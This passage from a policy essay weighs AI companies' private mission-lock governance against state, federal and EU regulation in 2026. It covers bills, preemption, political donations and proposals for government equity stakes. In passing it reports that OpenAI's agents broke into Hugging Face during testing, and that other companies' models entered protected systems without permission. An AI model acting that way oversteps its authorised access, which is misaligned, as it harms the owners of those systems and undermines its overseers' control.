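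Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits is weaker evidence for the mission lock. In the court's account of the negotiations, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy spoke for the company, and the trustees did not gain their majority on the board until April. Public benefit status gave the directors legal room to accept the loss, and Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. But Google, whose parent is an ordinary corporation, also declined in 2018 to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its employees protested.

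Private trusteeship therefore had little part in the year's clearest case of an AI company resisting a government. Executives made the decision, and judges appointed by presidents and confirmed by the Senate decided how far the government could punish them for it. Congress could still settle the underlying question by statute. A ban on both uses would mean that nobody had to rely on Anthropic to refuse them. If Congress expressly authorized them instead, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up.

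## Have these structures displaced public regulation, or can they work with it?

Private governance would displace public regulation if lawmakers or officials did less because a company pointed to its own structure. For example, a legislator might drop a bill on outside safety audits after hearing that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee already reviews new models. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have often disagreed about AI laws, and so have companies with no mission lock.

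To show that a mission lock displaced regulation, critics would have to show that a company cited its structure, that this persuaded an official, and that the official then did less than they otherwise would have. Lobbying against a bill does not prove displacement, because banks and oil companies without a mission lock lobby too.

### The nearest examples

The 2025 agreements come closest to displacing public regulation. Two attorneys general relied partly on OpenAI's private safety committee when they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. But neither attorney general had the power to set safety standards for AI companies, so the committee did not replace any public rule, and one of the two sued OpenAI a year later.

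The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a clearer case of officials accepting promises instead of law. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

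Four of the six companies have no mission lock, so a government that prefers promises to rules can get those promises from ordinary corporations. The accord did not stop Congress from working on a statute. Seven weeks later, one of the main House sponsors of an AI safety bill published an outline that made the bill stricter.

Some bills have failed for reasons unrelated to any company's structure. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration wanted a single, light national standard.

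Weak public oversight is sometimes a reason for relying on corporate governance rather than a result of it. Marquis, for example, favors relying more on corporate governance because federal oversight is weak.

Displacement could also leave no record. A lawmaker who trusts Anthropic might never draft a strict bill, and nobody would know why. The lack of direct evidence is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

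### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked California to do

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

Anthropic asked for amendments to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and got many of them. It wanted the state to have less power to enforce detailed rules in advance, and to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Legislators dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

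Anthropic's role in amending the bill is perhaps the best evidence of a milder kind of displacement. At its request, lawmakers left more to safety plans that companies would write themselves. But Anthropic's argument applied to every large developer's plans and did not depend on its trust. The amendments also made the bill easier to pass, so they may have been necessary to pass any law.

The next bill, SB 53, was narrower, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote, while OpenAI lobbied against it. In a public letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned about the cost of complying with state rules, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". It also suggested that California treat companies as compliant if they had made commitments under European rules or agreements with federal agencies. OpenAI was offering these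 public frameworks, rather than its own nonprofit, as a substitute for California's rules.

OpenAI changed its position within a year. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

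On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The rules would require common testing and independent assessment, stronger security and clear incident reporting, but only for the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. Newsom signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

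Lehane wrote that AI laboratories largely set their own rules, and that democratically accountable standards would replace this "fragmented system of private governance". He did not present the Foundation's control as a reason for lighter rules. A company trying to use its structure to avoid regulation would be unlikely to take this position. But Lehane was writing while California was investigating OpenAI, when the company had an obvious reason to look cooperative.

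One of the five goals in Anthropic's public benefit report is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". The company chose this goal and grades its own progress, but a trustee who wanted Anthropic to support a bill could cite it.

### Federal preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters here because states have written the main American rules for advanced AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

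In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. The proposal would have replaced binding rules with voluntary cooperation, though again not with nonprofit control. Amodei opposed broad preemption as "too blunt". By September 2026, Lehane wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, so that their laws could become the basis for a national law.

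The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which improved the prospects for her version.

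Industry groups still want uniform rules. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said his real concern was a "harmonized national approach". Utah's Doug Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, said he would bring it back. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

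### Political money

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters notes that they reportedly backed out of a promise to give another $25 million. OpenAI says the donation was personal. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total political giving for the election cycle at $50 million, most of it for Republican campaigns.

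Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In his congressional primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and its rival spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost, and that same month OpenAI praised the RAISE Act as a basis for federal law.

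OpenAI's mission lock could not have prevented the Brockmans' donation, because the Foundation has power over the company's decisions, not over how executives spend their own money. That legal distinction is sound, but it may not reassure a legislator who has just seen $8 million in spending defeat a colleague. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which formed to oppose Leading the Future, accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework.

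If the industry has discouraged regulation, it more likely did so through this kind of spending than through mission-locked structures displacing public rules. Donors don't need a mission lock to spend this way, and the group's other large donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

### Would companies without a lock have acted differently?

The table compares five companies on SB 1047 and on the European Union's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the binding EU AI Act.

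| Company | Mission lock | SB 1047 in 2024 | Safety chapter of the EU code in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and public benefit corporation | Favorable after amendments | Signed |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | None | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | None | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | None | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | Signed |

A mission lock does not predict these positions well. On SB 1047, OpenAI sided with Google and Meta, while Musk was closer to Anthropic. Musk's xAI hasn't been consistent either, since it later sued to block Colorado's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled.

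Anthropic has supported regulation more steadily than the others, but this does not prove that its trust is the reason. The same founders created the trust and set the company's policy, and their worries about AI could explain both. Supporting regulation may also benefit Anthropic commercially if compliance would cost its rivals more.

OpenAI's reversal is more informative because it happened within one company. OpenAI had the same legal structure in June 2026 as in September, but the Hugging Face incident and California's investigation came in between. These events explain its new position better than its structure does.

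### Voluntary promises under competition

Mission locks may not have displaced public rules, but they could make those rules less necessary if they held companies to their own safety promises. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

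A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public faces much the same danger and the company loses its influence over how the industry develops. But the old promise mattered most in that situation, because a company seldom needs a pledge to make it pause when it is far ahead and has little to lose by stopping.

Anthropic's trust could not have prevented the change on its own. Under the previous policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the trustees, who had no veto and had not yet gained their board majority.

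The new policy took effect on the day of Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic refused that ultimatum. The difference may arise because a company can keep refusing a customer whatever its rivals do, but may come to see a pause as pointless if those rivals carry on.

OpenAI and Google have loosened promises for similar reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Two months earlier, Google, which has no mission lock, had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing global competition. So competition seems to weaken promises under all three legal structures. In Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell asks whether freely available Chinese models will push American companies to loosen their guardrails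 further.

A law can solve part of this problem by placing the same duty on every competitor in its territory, so a careful company loses less by complying. It can't bind companies beyond its reach, which is why Lehane also called for compatible international standards.

### What statutes require

California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators followed with SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) describes the three measures as a harmonized approach. The EU AI Act goes further. Its safety duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and European officials gained the power to enforce them a year later.

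| Duty | OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yearly mission reports, required at OpenAI and voluntary at Anthropic | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework | A summary of training data; safety documents go mainly to regulators |
| Incident reporting | No duty to tell the public | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | To the state within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
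| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Officials can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| Power to stop a release | OpenAI's safety committee; Anthropic's directors | None | None | Officials can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Penalties | Directors can lose their seats | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

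The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A company with roughly that rate of revenue, $40 billion a year, could face a European fine of up to $1.2 billion.

State laws contribute most on disclosure, the area that private structures cover least. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, the victim had to discover and report the break-in itself. Lehane now wants companies to notify anyone whose protected systems their models enter without permission during testing. OpenAI's Foundation could have required this of OpenAI, but not of Anthropic or Meta, whose models caused similar incidents.

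OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model's release. State regulators lack that power, and OpenAI's June blueprint would have kept federal regulators from gaining it. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the blueprint proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluate models and recommend safeguards but have no authority to approve or block models. OpenAI did propose yearly outside audits and mandatory incident reporting, but directors whom the public cannot remove would still have made the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

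This is the strongest sign that private control might substitute for a public power, although OpenAI is not known to have argued that its committee made a federal veto unnecessary. OpenAI's position had also moved by September, when Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, though he didn't say that a regulator should be able to order a halt. Lau and colleagues report that the business group Leadership Now Project wants the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

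The federal government already influences releases without such a law. In June 2026, it restricted two Anthropic models through export controls, and OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Officials did not leave the decision to either company's directors, despite the companies' mission locks. But officials who make informal requests need not publish the standard they apply, and a company in political favor may get easier treatment.

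### How a law can build on a company's own rules

SB 53 offers one way to combine corporate governance with public regulation. Each company writes its own safety framework, and California can penalize the company for breaking it. The framework must also describe the internal governance the company uses to carry it out. If OpenAI promised in its framework that the Foundation's committee would review certain models, the state could fine OpenAI for releasing one without that review.

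Companies may promise less once their promises become enforceable. *Not For Private Gain* found this pattern at OpenAI. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI commits to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities and to work with outside testers. In the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI omits the first commitment and says only that it "may" seek outside input. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as which tests a company must run and which results require it to stop development.

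Public rules would also strengthen the private trustees. A director who wants to delay a model could cite a legal duty instead of asking colleagues to accept a personal judgment about risk. Rivals would face the same duty, so the company would be less likely to lose the market to them by delaying.

### Giving the public a say inside the company

Public authority could also be built into these corporate structures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* warns that this is hard to design, because people disagree about what the public interest requires and companies tend to drift back toward profit. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that consultation alone would not be enough, and that people also need to be able to challenge a company's decisions. The designs below differ mainly in how much power they would give the public to do that.

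**Public directors or trustees.** When Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. A similar law could reserve one of the five seats on Anthropic's trust, or two on OpenAI's Foundation, for public appointees. They could not outvote their colleagues, but they would see internal information and could object from inside. However, a president could appoint loyalists. In 2026, an administration that wanted to use Claude for surveillance could have had a trustee press Anthropic to allow it. Fixed terms would reduce this risk, as would having several public bodies choose the appointees.

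When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share", a single share that gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company could be limited to blocking a few acts, such as abolishing the trust or ending the safety committee's power to halt a release. This would let the government protect a mission lock without running the company. If the veto also covered products or contracts, officials could use it to reward friends, punish critics or protect jobs in a politically important state.

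OpenAI must currently give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before the Foundation gives up control. California law goes further for nonprofit hospitals, which need the attorney general's consent to sell their facilities. If lawmakers applied the same rule to mission-locked AI companies, an official could refuse a charter change without persuading a judge to block it. A company might then win consent by promising local jobs or investment, a risk that the 2025 agreements already illustrate. Such a trade would be harder to hide if the official had to publish reasons and outsiders could challenge the decision in court.

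Anthropic's trust did not have to make any public filings of its own, as loops noted. Despite three years of criticism, Anthropic published the trust agreement only when it applied to sell shares to the public and securities law required disclosure. Publication lets outsiders see who can override the trustees, though it gives nobody a vote. Lawmakers could require any company that advertises a mission lock to publish its governing agreement, whether or not the company is listed. Companies could still weaken the rule by moving important terms into side contracts, as OpenAI's unpublished agreements with its Foundation suggest.

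### OpenAI's offer of a government stake

OpenAI has proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the government, a plan that Sam Altman and White House officials discussed for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal. The shares would help start a fund that gives ordinary Americans part of the gains from AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute too, but none had said they would.

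The plan would share money but little power. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. If the stake were ordinary shares, however, the Foundation would still appoint the directors. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to win the administration's favor. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

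In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies' equity, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). In an ordinary company, half of the voting shares would bring the government close to full control. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general votes, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of them. The bill would have to override the special shares to give the public control of the board. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, opposed government equity but conceded that the idea appeals even to some conservatives, Fortune (2026) reports.

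Both plans would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the industry less strictly. If regulators ordered a safety delay that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion, the government would lose about $4 billion with a 5% stake and about $43 billion with half of the equity. A larger stake could therefore give the public more power over a company while making officials more reluctant to use that power for safety.

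Congress could reduce this conflict by keeping the fund separate from the agencies that regulate AI. It could also tax the companies instead, as Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, recommends. A tax would still give the government some interest in AI profits, but it would spread that interest across the whole industry, and no company could offer it as a favor. Anthropic has chosen a private alternative, pledging at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. That avoids making the regulator a stockholder, but it gives the public no vote on how to spend the money.
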